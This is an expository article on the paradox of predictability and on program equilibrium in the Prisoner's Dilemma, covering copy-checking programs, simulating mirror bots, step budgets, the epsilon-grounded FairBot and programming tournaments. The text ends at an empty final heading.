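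This objection is reasonable if the avoider is a person, who must choose at some point. It is weaker for Turing machines, which have no time limit. A diagonal program that receives its predictor's code as input can run that code for as long as it takes, so it defeats every predictor that eventually answers.

### Announcing the prediction at a fixed time

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009), the avoider sees the prediction, so he doesn't need to recompute it. For example, a voter will vote 0 or 1 in a referendum at 11:00. A predictor studies the situation from 9:00 and must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at 10:00. The voter reads the slip and always votes the other way.

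Let P be the number on the slip and A the vote. The predictor needs P = A, but the voter makes A = not-P. The prediction would therefore have to satisfy P = not-P, which no number does. This is the same "opposite" reaction that made correct forecasts impossible for programs. It doesn't require free will, since a simple circuit can react the same way.

Rummens and Cuypers argue that more knowledge would not help the predictor. Suppose the predictor writes 0 by default whenever it can't find a correct answer. Everyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can then work out that the predictor will write 0 and the voter will vote 1. But the predictor can't write 1, because the voter would then vote 0.

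This case also shows that Scriven was wrong to infer that true information about the avoider cannot imply a particular choice. The information in the example implies that the vote will be 1, but the predictor can't write this on the slip without making it false. Rummens and Cuypers say Scriven confused what follows logically from the information with what a physical predictor can derive and write down.

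### Embedded and external predictors

Rummens and Cuypers use this distinction to separate two kinds of predictor. An embedded predictor is part of the universe it predicts, so its predictions are physical events that can have effects. An external predictor observes the universe from outside without influencing it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew all the forces in nature and the positions of all its parts, and could calculate the entire future. Rummens and Cuypers accept that a deterministic universe is predictable in this way, but only by an external predictor.

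They explain the difference by counting equations. In a deterministic universe, the initial state fixes both the embedded predictor's output P and the avoider's action A. An external observer can calculate both and set its own prediction, P\*, equal to A. An embedded predictor succeeds only if P equals A. This requirement adds a third equation but no third unknown, so there may be no solution.

When the action depends on the prediction, a correct prediction P must satisfy P = f(P), where f gives the avoider's action for each prediction. Most of the possible functions f allow a solution, although Rummens and Cuypers expect most such equations to have none and treat an avoider who always does what is predicted as an exception. With two options, as with the programs described earlier, only one function in four has no solution. With n options, the share with no solution is (1 − 1/n)^n, which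 is about 35 percent for ten options and never exceeds 37 percent. Real reactions need not be spread evenly over these functions, but it is not true in general that revealing a prediction makes it false.

Many predictions also have no noticeable effect on what they predict. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of an astronomer predicting Jupiter's orbit, who can safely ignore the gravitational pull of her own calculations. An embedded predictor can therefore predict many events accurately, but not all.

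### When speed matters

Lewis and Richardson's argument depends on who has enough computing time. Rummens and Cuypers deny that speed is the root of the problem, and they consider three ways in which it might matter:

- If both sides have limited speed, a fast enough predictor may win, but for every predictor we can imagine a faster avoider.
- If both are infinitely fast, the predictor's answer alternates between 0 and 1 forever.
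- If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can wait until the avoider has no time left to react. But this is hardly a prediction, since it comes just before the act.

They conclude that fixing the time of the prediction makes speed irrelevant in all three cases, because the avoider always has time to respond.

This is correct if the avoider sees the prediction. Suppose the prediction is due after 100 seconds and the choice after 150. The avoider has 50 seconds to read one symbol and choose the opposite. A predictor that computes a thousand times faster would still be wrong, because the avoider would reverse whatever it wrote. Lewis and Richardson agree that an avoider who hears the prediction will choose against it.

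The result is different if the prediction stays secret. Suppose again that each side needs 10 more steps than the other has, and that both compute one step per second. The predictor has 100 steps by its deadline and needs 160, so it fails. The avoider has 150 steps by the time of its choice and needs 110, so it finishes. If the predictor computes two steps per second with the same deadline, it has 200 steps, enough for the 160 it needs. The avoider now needs 210 steps and still has 150, so it cannot finish, and the secret prediction is correct.

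Speed can therefore decide the outcome in Scriven's original case, where the avoider has to work out the prediction. Rummens and Cuypers say this case has the same structure as theirs, because both sides' behaviour depends on a shared past from which the avoider can calculate P. But they assume that the avoider can finish this calculation, which Lewis and Richardson question. So Rummens and Cuypers are right about revealed predictions but not about secret ones, where Lewis and Richardson are right.

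In a later paper, *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) says that an embedded predictor can store the correct answer in its memory, where it is a physical event like any other, but cannot reveal it without making it wrong. Rummens adds that secretly using the answer may also give it away, because the avoider can sometimes infer the prediction from the predictor's behaviour. Scriven's insurance agent revealed his expectation this way when he refused to cover the driver.

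### Laplace's predictor and the two lights

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, illustrates the problem with a box that has a red light and a green light. Entering the prediction "red" turns on the green light, and entering "green" turns on the red one. Nothing in deterministic physics prevents us from building such a box, which Ismael calls a counterpredictive device. But if a being like Laplace's could exist inside a deterministic universe, it seems that it should be able to predict which light will come on, and that the box should be able to make that prediction false.

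Ismael's solution has two parts. She first argues that determinism does not imply that such a being could exist inside the universe. In Newton's physics, no list of past events determines a later event, since we can always imagine an additional object whose force changes the result. We would also have to know that the list is complete, and an observer inside the universe could collect facts forever without learning this.

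Special relativity strengthens the point, because no influence can travel faster than light. Suppose the box will turn on a light in one second. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in that time, so a flash now 200,000 kilometres away could reach the box and disturb it before then. An observer beside the box can't have any information about the flash yet. Ismael concludes that nobody inside the universe can have all the information that determines a future event early enough to feed a prediction into the box.

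The second part of her solution is that the prediction interferes with the event it predicts. The predictor needs to know what someone will enter into the box, but that depends on the prediction. A predictor who keeps the prediction hidden doesn't face this problem.

The second part is enough to explain the failure. If the box stands in a shielded room, where nothing from outside can disturb it during the next second, a predictor who knows exactly how it works still can't enter the right colour. Ismael's argument about distant events gives a reason to doubt that Laplace's being could exist inside the universe, but even a predictor with complete knowledge would fail in the same way.

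Ismael also objects to Lloyd's explanation of why people feel free, which depended on how long it takes to predict a decision. She argues that computing time doesn't matter, because even a person who could quickly simulate her own decision could treat the result as new information and decide differently. Ismael thinks this ability to defy any revealed prediction better explains the feeling of freedom. Rummens and Cuypers also think this ability may matter for free will, but they warn against treating unpredictability itself as freedom. A machine can be unpredictable without being free, and someone who plans to help a neighbour repair a shed is no less free because a friend predicted it.

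### Does the impossibility need an explanation?

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor could exist. They compare it to telling someone that you correctly predict he will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and that because he has heard this, he will choose not to have them. The statement contradicts itself, whatever the speaker knows. The conflict doesn't depend on calculation or determinism, because it arises even for a being that simply receives information from the future.

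Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the situation is logically impossible, but would still like an explanation of why, if there is one. Mathematicians who have proved a theorem often keep looking for a proof that shows why it is true. Dorst's explanation uses the Humean view of laws of nature, on which laws are patterns in the whole history of the universe, including its future. Other philosophers think laws exist now and produce or constrain what happens next. If the Humeans are right, the laws partly depend on events that have not happened yet, including what the box will do. Dorst argues that a predictor with such a box in its future therefore cannot know the laws. He says Ismael proposed this solution in a 2016 book and later abandoned it.

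But the predictor doesn't need to be ignorant of anything. It could know that it will enter "red" and that the green light will therefore come on. This belief is correct and involves no contradiction, but the predictor can't enter what it believes. Dorst's puzzle arises only if the predictor must enter its real prediction, so we can explain the impossibility by that requirement without settling what laws of nature are.

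Another explanation connects the paradox to the halting problem. Rummens argues that undecidability, the absence of any general method for finding the answer, is not the source of every case. If the predictor has a default rule, everyone can work out both the prediction and the action. The same is true if it refuses to answer or makes a "random" choice by a deterministic procedure, as long as the observer knows the procedure. The box with two lights supports Rummens, since it always responds and so raises no question about halting. It resembles Turing's proof in that both reverse an answer.

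In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács (2024) prefers the explanation based on the halting problem. Takács treats the paradox as a logical contradiction in "scientific determinism" and tries to use it to refute that view. The refutation works only if scientific determinism claims that someone inside the universe can correctly announce every future event. The paradox does not contradict the claim that the past and the laws of nature fix the future.

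Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox shows nothing about determinism, even though he would like to believe in a free will that physical laws do not determine. His main example is a row of five dominoes with a heavy block that fits into either of two slots near the last one. In one slot the block holds the last domino up, and in the other it lets the domino fall. An outside predictor can easily tell what will happen in each case. But the rules require the predictor to signal "fall" by putting the block where it holds the domino up, and "stand" by putting it where the domino will fall. Leaving out the word "prediction" makes it clear that the rules require something physically impossible.

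Putting the predictor inside the system gives the same result. Syrakos imagines a computer in a sealed room that simulates everything there, including itself, and then moves the block with a mechanical arm. The simulation gets stuck at the arm's movement, which depends on a prediction that the computer has not finished. If the computer starts by assuming that the domino will fall, it calculates that the arm will use the block to hold the domino up, so the domino will stand. If it then assumes that the domino will stand, it calculates that the domino will fall, and so on without ever settling on an answer.

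Syrakos is right that the paradox does not make a deterministic future any less fixed, but it does refute the idea that a powerful enough inhabitant of such a universe could truthfully announce everything in advance. Although Syrakos considers this obvious, it is a real limit on predictors that are part of the universe they predict.

He also claims that no computer can predict its own future state, even if nothing contradicts the prediction. Suppose that at any time t, its memory represents its complete state at time 2t. That state would represent the state at 4t, which would represent the state at 8t, and so on. Even one millisecond of calculation would therefore reveal the computer's entire future. Syrakos says this is impossible because a finite memory cannot hold infinite information. But an isolated computer with finite memory must eventually repeat a configuration, so a finite description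 covers its whole future. The argument also applies only to predictions of the complete state, not to the announcement of a single output.

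## Two programs that run each other under a time limit

Unlike Scriven's avoider, who wants the prediction about him to fail, two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma may both benefit from successful prediction, since each might cooperate if it could confirm that the other will. But each has to predict a program that is trying to predict it. The earliest programs that cooperated in this game avoided this problem by comparing their source code instead of predicting each other.

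### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In 1984, Preston McAfee described the copy-checking program, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) presented the same idea, and Ariel Rubinstein studied games of this kind in a 1998 book.

Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's early work on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The copy-checking program compares the two programs' texts without working out what either program does, so it runs no simulation that could fail to finish. Tennenholtz also used a programming language without loops, in which every program halts.

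Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria built with the same method can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In this game, it is 1. For example, both players could submit a program that, if the texts match, always cooperates as player 1 and cooperates half the time as player 2. Player 1 then expects 1.5 and player 2 expects 3.5. Even player 1 has no reason to switch programs, because player 2's program would then defect and player 1 would get at most 1.

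All of this depends on an exact match, so even one extra space breaks it. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) that Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory, so the two versions would defect against each other.

Oesterheld gives a smaller example in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One person writes a program that cooperates if the two programs' texts are equal and otherwise defects, and another writes one that defects if the texts are different and otherwise cooperates. Filan adds that these programs behave differently, since each cooperates only with its own text. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that programmers would then have to anticipate one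 another's programs.

### Running the opponent and copying its move

A more flexible program could run its opponent and respond to what the opponent does, however the code is written. A simple version, which we can call a mirror program, has two instructions:

1. Run the opponent's program, and give it the mirror program's text as the text of the program it faces.
2. When this simulation halts, output the same move.

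The mirror program cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. If the simulated copy of an opponent makes the same move as the opponent itself, the opponent can't defect while the mirror cooperates.

However, two mirror programs that play each other never finish, as LaVictoire and colleagues note, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again. Counting steps proves this, as it does for a program that runs a complete copy of itself. If both mirrors finished, each would have run for longer than the other, which is impossible. If the rules treat a program that never halts as defecting, both players get 1, even though each program would have cooperated with one that cooperates.

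### Time limits and defaults

Suppose each program may use 1,000 steps. The mirror program now runs its opponent for up to 990 steps, keeps the last ten for its own output, and outputs a default if the simulation does not finish. When two such programs run each other, each simulated copy also spends up to 990 steps on a simulation of its own. The copy starts later than the program that runs it, so that program reaches its 990-step limit before the copy produces an output. Both programs then output their defaults, so the simulations do not affect the result.

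If the default is to defect, both players get 1. If the default is to cooperate, both get 3, but another program can exploit the mirror by counting until step 995 and then defecting. The mirror's simulation ends before the count does, so the mirror cooperates by default. If simulating one step takes ten real steps, the mirror gets through only 99 of its opponent's steps, so counting to 100 is enough.

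| Mirror program's default | Against the same program | Against a program that stalls and then defects | Against a program that cooperates at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Defaulting to defection keeps the mirror from stalling, but two such mirrors are not a program equilibrium. Either player could switch to a program that cooperates immediately. The other player's mirror would finish simulating that program in time and cooperate too, so both would get 3 instead of 1. This new pair is not an equilibrium either, because the player with the mirror could switch to a program that always defects and get 4.

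Different time limits let one simulation finish, as they did for Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider. Suppose one mirror stops simulating after 100 steps and cooperates by default, while the other stops after 990 steps and defects by default. If each simulated step takes one real step, the first mirror cooperates at about step 110. The second mirror's simulation then finishes with that result, so it cooperates as well. Both players get 3, but the mirror with the short limit would lose to any program that stalls for more than 100 steps and then defects.

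### Passing on part of the budget

A reader commenting on *A failed solution to open-source game theory* (2026), an online post about programs that read each other's code, suggests giving each program a limited number of steps, which the reader calls "gas". A program gives part of its gas to every simulation it runs, and the simulated programs can pass on part of their share in the same way.

Suppose a mirror program starts with 1,024 steps and always passes on half of what it has. The first simulated copy gets 512 steps, the next gets 256, and the tenth gets 1. The tenth copy has nothing to pass on, so it outputs its default, which we assume takes one step. The ninth copy outputs the same move, and so does each earlier copy, up to the original program. If the default is to cooperate, two mirror programs both cooperate.

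This arrangement also offers a way to deal with stalling. The mirror could be written to cooperate when it has too few steps to start a simulation, and to defect when it starts one that does not finish. Two mirrors would still cooperate, because every copy in the chain finishes within its allotment. But the mirror would defect against a program that counts to 600 and then defects, because that program would not finish within the 512 steps it gets in the simulation.

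A program can still exploit this mirror by checking its own budget. It defects if it has the full 1,024 steps and cooperates if it has fewer. The mirror runs a copy with 512 steps, which cooperates, so the mirror cooperates too. The real program has 1,024 steps, so it defects and gets 4, while the mirror gets 0. The simulation predicted the wrong move because the copy had a smaller budget than the real program.

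The mirror could give the copy 512 steps but report 1,024. This would expose the program that checks its budget, but it would also stop two mirrors from cooperating. The simulated mirror would set aside 512 steps for its own simulation and run out before that simulation returned an answer. Every later copy would receive the same false figure, so none would receive one low enough to make it stop simulating. The chain ends properly only if the copies have access to their remaining step count, which is the information the exploiting program uses. Programs that stop at random can end the chain without this information.

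### Testing the opponent against another player

*A failed solution* describes an attempt to avoid mutual simulation by testing whether an opponent is "nice", meaning it won't exploit a player it predicts will cooperate. The first version, NiceProbeSimulator, runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, then cooperates if the opponent did and defects otherwise. Two NiceProbeSimulators finish quickly and cooperate with each other.

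But an opponent can recognise the test, because a program that always cooperates ignores the code it faces. The opponent can run the program it faces on an empty input and copy the answer, or defect if there is an error. In the test, the program that always cooperates still answers "cooperate", so the opponent cooperates and passes. In the real game, NiceProbeSimulator causes an error by trying to run the empty input as a program, so the opponent defects. The same trick works against a test with any player that ignores its opponent's code.

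The second attempt, NiceProbeInspector, reads the opponent's code instead of running it. Wherever that code would simulate NiceProbeInspector's move against the opponent, NiceProbeInspector replaces the simulation with the answer "cooperate". It then checks whether the edited code can still defect, and cooperates if not. A mirror program passes because its edited code can only cooperate.

NiceProbeInspector must not replace other simulations with "cooperate". Suppose an opponent simulates NiceProbeInspector against a program that always defects, and cooperates only if NiceProbeInspector cooperates there. Replacing that simulation with "cooperate" would make the opponent look nice, but in the real game the simulation would return "defect", so the opponent would defect. The rules would also have to forbid tricks that disguise a simulation, such as renaming the opponent's program before running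 it.

Even with these changes, two NiceProbeInspectors defect against each other. Neither one simulates its opponent, so there is no simulation to replace, and the analysis can't determine what the code will do.

NiceProbeInspector can lose to BudgetBot, a mirror program that defects by default. BudgetBot runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the move, or defects if time runs out. NiceProbeInspector replaces BudgetBot's simulation with "cooperate", finds that the edited code always cooperates, and so cooperates. In the real game, however, BudgetBot has to run NiceProbeInspector's whole analysis. If that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects and gets 4, while NiceProbeInspector gets 0.

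BudgetBot would have cooperated if it had not run out of time. To rule this out, NiceProbeInspector would have to work out how long BudgetBot needs to simulate it. That depends on how long NiceProbeInspector takes to analyse BudgetBot, so the two programs would again depend on each other. The post leaves open whether a test could prevent both exploitation and this kind of failure without going back to simulation.

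### Tournaments

Programmers have tried these ideas in online tournaments. Alex Mennen ran one on the forum LessWrong and published the scores in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013). Another took place there in 2014. Isaac King later ran one on the prediction market site Manifold, under the title *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*

| | LessWrong, 2013 | LessWrong, 2014 | Manifold |
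|---|---|---|---|
| Games per pair | 1 | 100, with weaker programs eliminated in stages | 1 to 100, chosen at random |
| Access to the opponent | Read and run its code | Run its code only | Read and run its code |
| Time limit per move | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Entries | 21 | 11 | 62, of which 42 were valid |
| Winner | A program that moved at random | Two simulating programs, tied | A simulating program |

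In the 2013 tournament, a program that ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector. The top three entries ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. Margaret Sy's winning program scored 39 points and defected 80 percent of the time. A mirror program that simulated it once would have a 20 percent chance of seeing it cooperate, but even then Sy's program would have an 80 percent chance of defecting in the real game.

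Luck affected the ranking, because each pair played only once. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program came third and an entry by a participant called Quinn came first. Quinn's entry cooperated with the three entries that always cooperated, and against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it twice without a timer took 18 seconds, missed the ten-second limit, and got 0 instead of the 1 it would have got for defecting. Quinn's entry got 1 either way, so the delay lowered only the rival's score.

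Five of the more elaborate simulating entries came second, fourth, fifth, 14th and 15th in the rerun. This is weak evidence for simulation, since the second-place entry had defected against every opponent in the original tournament. The 14th-place entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that used the language's standard command for running other code.

In the 2014 tournament, repeated games gave programs a way to avoid simulating each other endlessly. Before a move, a program could simulate its opponent in a later game. The simulated opponent might then simulate a game later still, but the chain had to end by the 100th game. One of the winners, CheeseBot, used simulations to check whether its opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if so. The other, DavidMonRoBot, ran simulations for only a few hundred milliseconds, so opponents were less likely to run out of time while simulating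 it. The two tied for first in 968 of 1,000 runs, usually with a third simulating program. A program that ran no simulations had the second-highest average score but never won a run.

Measuring time with a clock caused its own problems. The function that limited how long a simulation could run also caught the stop signals meant for other simulations, so nested time limits could give the wrong result. While people were still writing their entries, a participant found the error and proposed a repair, but it left some results dependent on which timer went off first.

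The tournament on Manifold limited programs to 240 characters, and any program that took more than a second to answer was disqualified from the whole tournament. King excluded eight of the 62 submissions before the start and removed another 12 during the tournament. Eight of those 12 had syntax errors, three returned invalid moves, and one failed when it simulated a particular opponent. Filan, who came third, recalls that simple checks of the opponent's text were useful for people who couldn't fit a better method into such a short program.

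The winning program, by a participant called Multicore, scored 85 points, just above the 84 that every program would have got if all had cooperated. A tit-for-tat program, which copied its opponent's previous move, got 66. One that always defected got 57, and one that always cooperated got 42. Multicore's program simulated what its opponent would do in the current game and in the next two if Multicore's program defected twice. If the opponent would cooperate now and then punish both defections, the program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected.

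Multicore's program avoided the regress by giving the simulated opponent the text of a tit-for-tat program instead of its own. An opponent that simulated back would run tit-for-tat, which answers immediately. The program also hid its simulations from entries designed to detect the tournament's standard simulation function. But an opponent could still have detected the simulation by checking whether it had received the text of tit-for-tat.

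## Programs that simulate each other and stop at random

A step budget keeps two mirror programs from simulating each other forever, but an opponent can exploit the budget. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes ending the simulations at random instead.

### The epsilon-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the epsilon-grounded FairBot, has two instructions:

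1. With a small probability ε (epsilon), cooperate and halt.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with FairBot as the program it faces, and output the same move.

Suppose both players submit FairBot with ε = 0.05. Player 1's program has a 5 percent chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs a copy of player 2's program, which also has a 5 percent chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs a copy of player 1's, and so on. The chance that the chain continues past k calls is 0.95^k, which is about 0.6 percent for k = 100 and approaches 0 as k grows, so the program halts with probability 1.

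Let N be the average number of calls, counting the real program as the first. The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it makes another call, which starts a chain that also averages N calls. So N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, there are 20 calls on average, made up of the real program and 19 simulations.

The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that ran it copies this move, and so on back to the real program. Player 2's real program runs a separate chain, usually of a different length, with the same result, so both players always cooperate.

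Only one of the two programs needs to stop at random. If a mirror program plays FairBot with ε = 0.05, only every second call can end the chain, so the mirror's chain takes 40 calls on average.

These averages measure running time fairly if the programming language can run another program directly. Suppose instead that each program has to interpret the next one, using ten steps for every step it simulates. Each further level then takes ten times as many steps but is only 5 percent less likely to be reached. The programs still halt with probability 1, but the average number of steps is infinite.

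### Why neither player gains by switching

Suppose player 2 submits some other program, which cooperates against FairBot with probability q. FairBot either cooperates immediately or copies a simulated move, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Player 2 receives 3 when FairBot cooperates and takes 1 when its own program defects. On average it gets

3(ε + (1 − ε)q) + (1 − q) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

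If ε is below 2/3, this rises with q, so player 2 does best by always cooperating, which gives it 3. At 2/3, every value of q gives 3, and above 2/3, player 2 does best by always defecting. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium for any positive ε up to 2/3. The limit depends on the payoffs. If cooperating gave the other player only 1.1 instead of 3, ε could be at most about 0.09.

The calculation assumes that the real program and its simulated copy cooperate with the same probability. They do, because both receive FairBot's text and fresh random bits, and nothing in this input shows which of them is real. If the rules let a program detect whether another program had started it, player 2 could cooperate only in simulations and get 4.

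Against a program that always defects, FairBot gets 0 if it cooperates immediately and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − ε. Defecting would have given it 1, so it loses ε on average. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes two FairBots run longer when they play each other.

| ε | Average calls when two FairBots play | FairBot's payoff against constant defection | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
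| 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.003 |

If the rules count running forever as defection, an opponent that runs forever does no better than one that defects. FairBot's simulation of that opponent never ends either, so FairBot also counts as defecting unless it cooperated immediately.

### Turning repeated-game strategies into programs

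FairBot resembles tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's previous move. The last program in a chain of FairBots makes the opening move, and every other program responds to the move of the one it ran. Oesterheld uses this resemblance to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs for a two-player game played once. The program outputs the strategy's opening move with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and outputs the strategy's response to the opponent's move.

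The matching repeated game ends after each round with probability ε, and the programs' real moves correspond to its last round. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy. He told Filan that one of these is exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can get than the player using the strategy. By the formulas above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q gets 4ε(1 − q) more than FairBot, or at most 4ε. Tit for tat can be exploited by the same amount. Against constant defection, it gets 0 in the first round while the opponent gets 4, and both get 1 in every later round. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the gap is 4ε per round.

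The program game does not match the repeated game exactly. Suppose both programs copy the other player's move, but player 1's opens by cooperating and player 2's by defecting. In the repeated game, one player would cooperate and the other defect in every round. In the program game, each real program runs its own chain of simulations, and its move depends on whose copy ends that chain, so sometimes both programs cooperate or both defect. The average payoffs are still the same, because in this Prisoner's Dilemma each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. In games without this property, the average payoffs can differ.

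The construction also leaves out many strategies, because the program has only one move to respond to. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever, needs the opponent's whole history. Another well-known strategy repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it also needs its own last move. A program could get this information by running more simulations, but then it might never halt.

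### Too many simulations with three players

The same problem arises when a program has two opponents and simulates both. With probability ε it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it makes two new calls, so each call leads to 2(1 − ε) calls on average. With ε = 0.05, each call leads to an average of 1.9 more, and the tenth level of simulation contains about 613 calls on average. The average total number of calls is infinite unless ε is greater than 1/2.

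Usually the programs never finish. Let h be the probability that a call finishes. A call finishes if it stops immediately, which has probability ε, or if both of its simulations finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2 the probability is no higher than ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05 this limit is about 5.3 percent, slightly above the 5 percent chance of stopping at the first call. Setting ε above 1/2 would ensure that the programs finish, but the program would then cooperate more than half the time without checking anyone.

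Simulating one opponent is enough to sustain cooperation in some three-player games. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates a randomly chosen opponent and copies its move. If player 1 instead defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains q from its own defections and loses the sum of the other two players' defection probabilities, so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting in response punishes every other player.

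Cooper and colleagues also give a game in which this does matter. Each player's payoff is the sum of the amounts it gets from all three players' actions:

| Action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Player 1 punishes player 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Player 2 cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player 2 defects | 0 | 8 | 0 |
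| Player 3 cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Player 3 defects | 0 | 0 | 8 |

If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 2 can gain 5 by defecting, but loses 3 if player 3 defects in response and another 3 if player 1 punishes player 2. Deterring player 2 therefore requires both responses.

But player 1 can run only one simulation. If it simulates player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may have defected first or may have been responding to a defection by player 2. If player 2 defected first, punishing player 3 gives player 2 another 3.

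Suppose ε is small enough to ignore and player 1 always simulates player 2. This deters player 2, who would gain 5 by defecting but lose 6 as a result. But if player 3 defects, player 2 defects in response, and player 1 sees only player 2's defection and punishes player 2. Player 3 gains 5 from defecting, loses 3 from player 2's response, and gains 3 from player 1's mistake, for a net gain of 5. If player 1 instead simulates either player with equal probability, its correct and mistaken punishments cancel out on average, and a defector has an average net gain of 2.

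Cooper and colleagues prove that no other probabilities work. To deter player 2, player 1's chance of simulating player 2 must exceed its chance of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3. To deter player 3, the reverse must hold.

### Drawing the depth from a shared random sequence

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to fix the depth of the simulations before starting any of them. All the programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then proceeds as follows:

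1. Count how many numbers come before the first one that is below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, output the strategy's opening move.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including its own, with the first T numbers removed from the sequence. Do this again with the first T − 1 numbers removed, and so on until only the first number is removed.
4. Treat the results as rounds 1 to T of a repeated game, and output the strategy's move for the next round.

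For example, if ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, then T is 3. With three numbers removed, the sequence starts with 0.02, so the simulated programs make their opening moves. With two removed, it starts with 0.88, and the simulated programs respond to one earlier round. With one removed, they respond to two earlier rounds. The real programs then choose their moves for the fourth round in response to the first three.

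Every simulation receives a shorter sequence than the program that runs it, so the simulations are never nested more than T deep. With ε = 0.05, T is 19 on average. A program cannot determine how many levels lie above it. If three numbers remain before the stopping point, it could be the real program in a game where T is 3, or a simulation in a game where T is 10. With a fixed budget of 1,024 steps, by contrast, a program that had all 1,024 had to be the real one.

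The number of calls can still be enormous. With three players it is 4^T − 1, which is 63 when T is 3 and about 275 billion when T is 19. But nearly all of these calls are repeats, since there are only three different simulations for each round. If the programs store and reuse each result (memoization), they need at most 57 simulations when T is 19. The average running time is then finite, provided that the strategies don't take too long to compute. Without memoization, the average is infinite when at least two programs have an ε below 1/2, although the programs still halt with probability 1.

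This algorithm solves the three-player game above. Player 1 cooperates until it sees a defection and then punishes whoever defected first, while players 2 and 3 cooperate until either of them defects. The simulated rounds are in order, so player 1 can identify the first defector.

Programs may also have private random numbers, which could hide a deviation. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, a thief picks one of 20 things to steal, and the others can stop the theft only if they know which one. The algorithm therefore replaces any simulated move that relied on private random numbers with a special symbol, and the other players' strategies can punish a player for producing that symbol.

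The players could also create the shared sequence themselves. Each would include a random string of bits in its program, and the programs would combine the strings to generate the sequence. No player can influence the result as long as the others choose their strings at random. But a finite string can produce only finitely many sequences, so T would have a maximum, and a program that knew it had reached the maximum could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that longer strings would make the maximum too hard to compute. The possible gain from defecting also shrinks as the strings get longer.

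Filan objected that the players would still have to agree on which random sequence to use and how to read it. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback that his original two-player program doesn't have. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt but no longer follow a single repeated game.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz's folk theorem for programs that compare texts describes the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. These are exactly the payoffs that players can reach by choosing independently and that give each player at least its threat point.

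Cooper and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their simulating programs when the programs share a random sequence. Their version requires each player to get strictly more than its threat point, but it also allows payoffs that the players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. Meeting at the first is worth 2 to one friend and 1 to the other, these values are swapped at the second, and missing each other is worth nothing. If they choose the café with a shared coin flip, each gets 1.5 on average, which they can't both get by choosing independently.

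The proof follows the usual argument for repeated games. A player who deviates may gain in one round, but the others then hold it to its threat point in all later rounds. If ε is small enough, the later losses outweigh the gain. In the three-player game, player 1 has a threat point of 0 and the other two each have a threat point of 5, so the equilibrium in which everyone gets 6 meets the requirement.

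Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about such theorems, because they allow many bad equilibria as well as good ones. A player's threat point can be very low, and in some equilibria the player gets hardly more than that. With so many equilibria possible, players who write their programs separately may also aim for different ones.

### What changes without shared randomness

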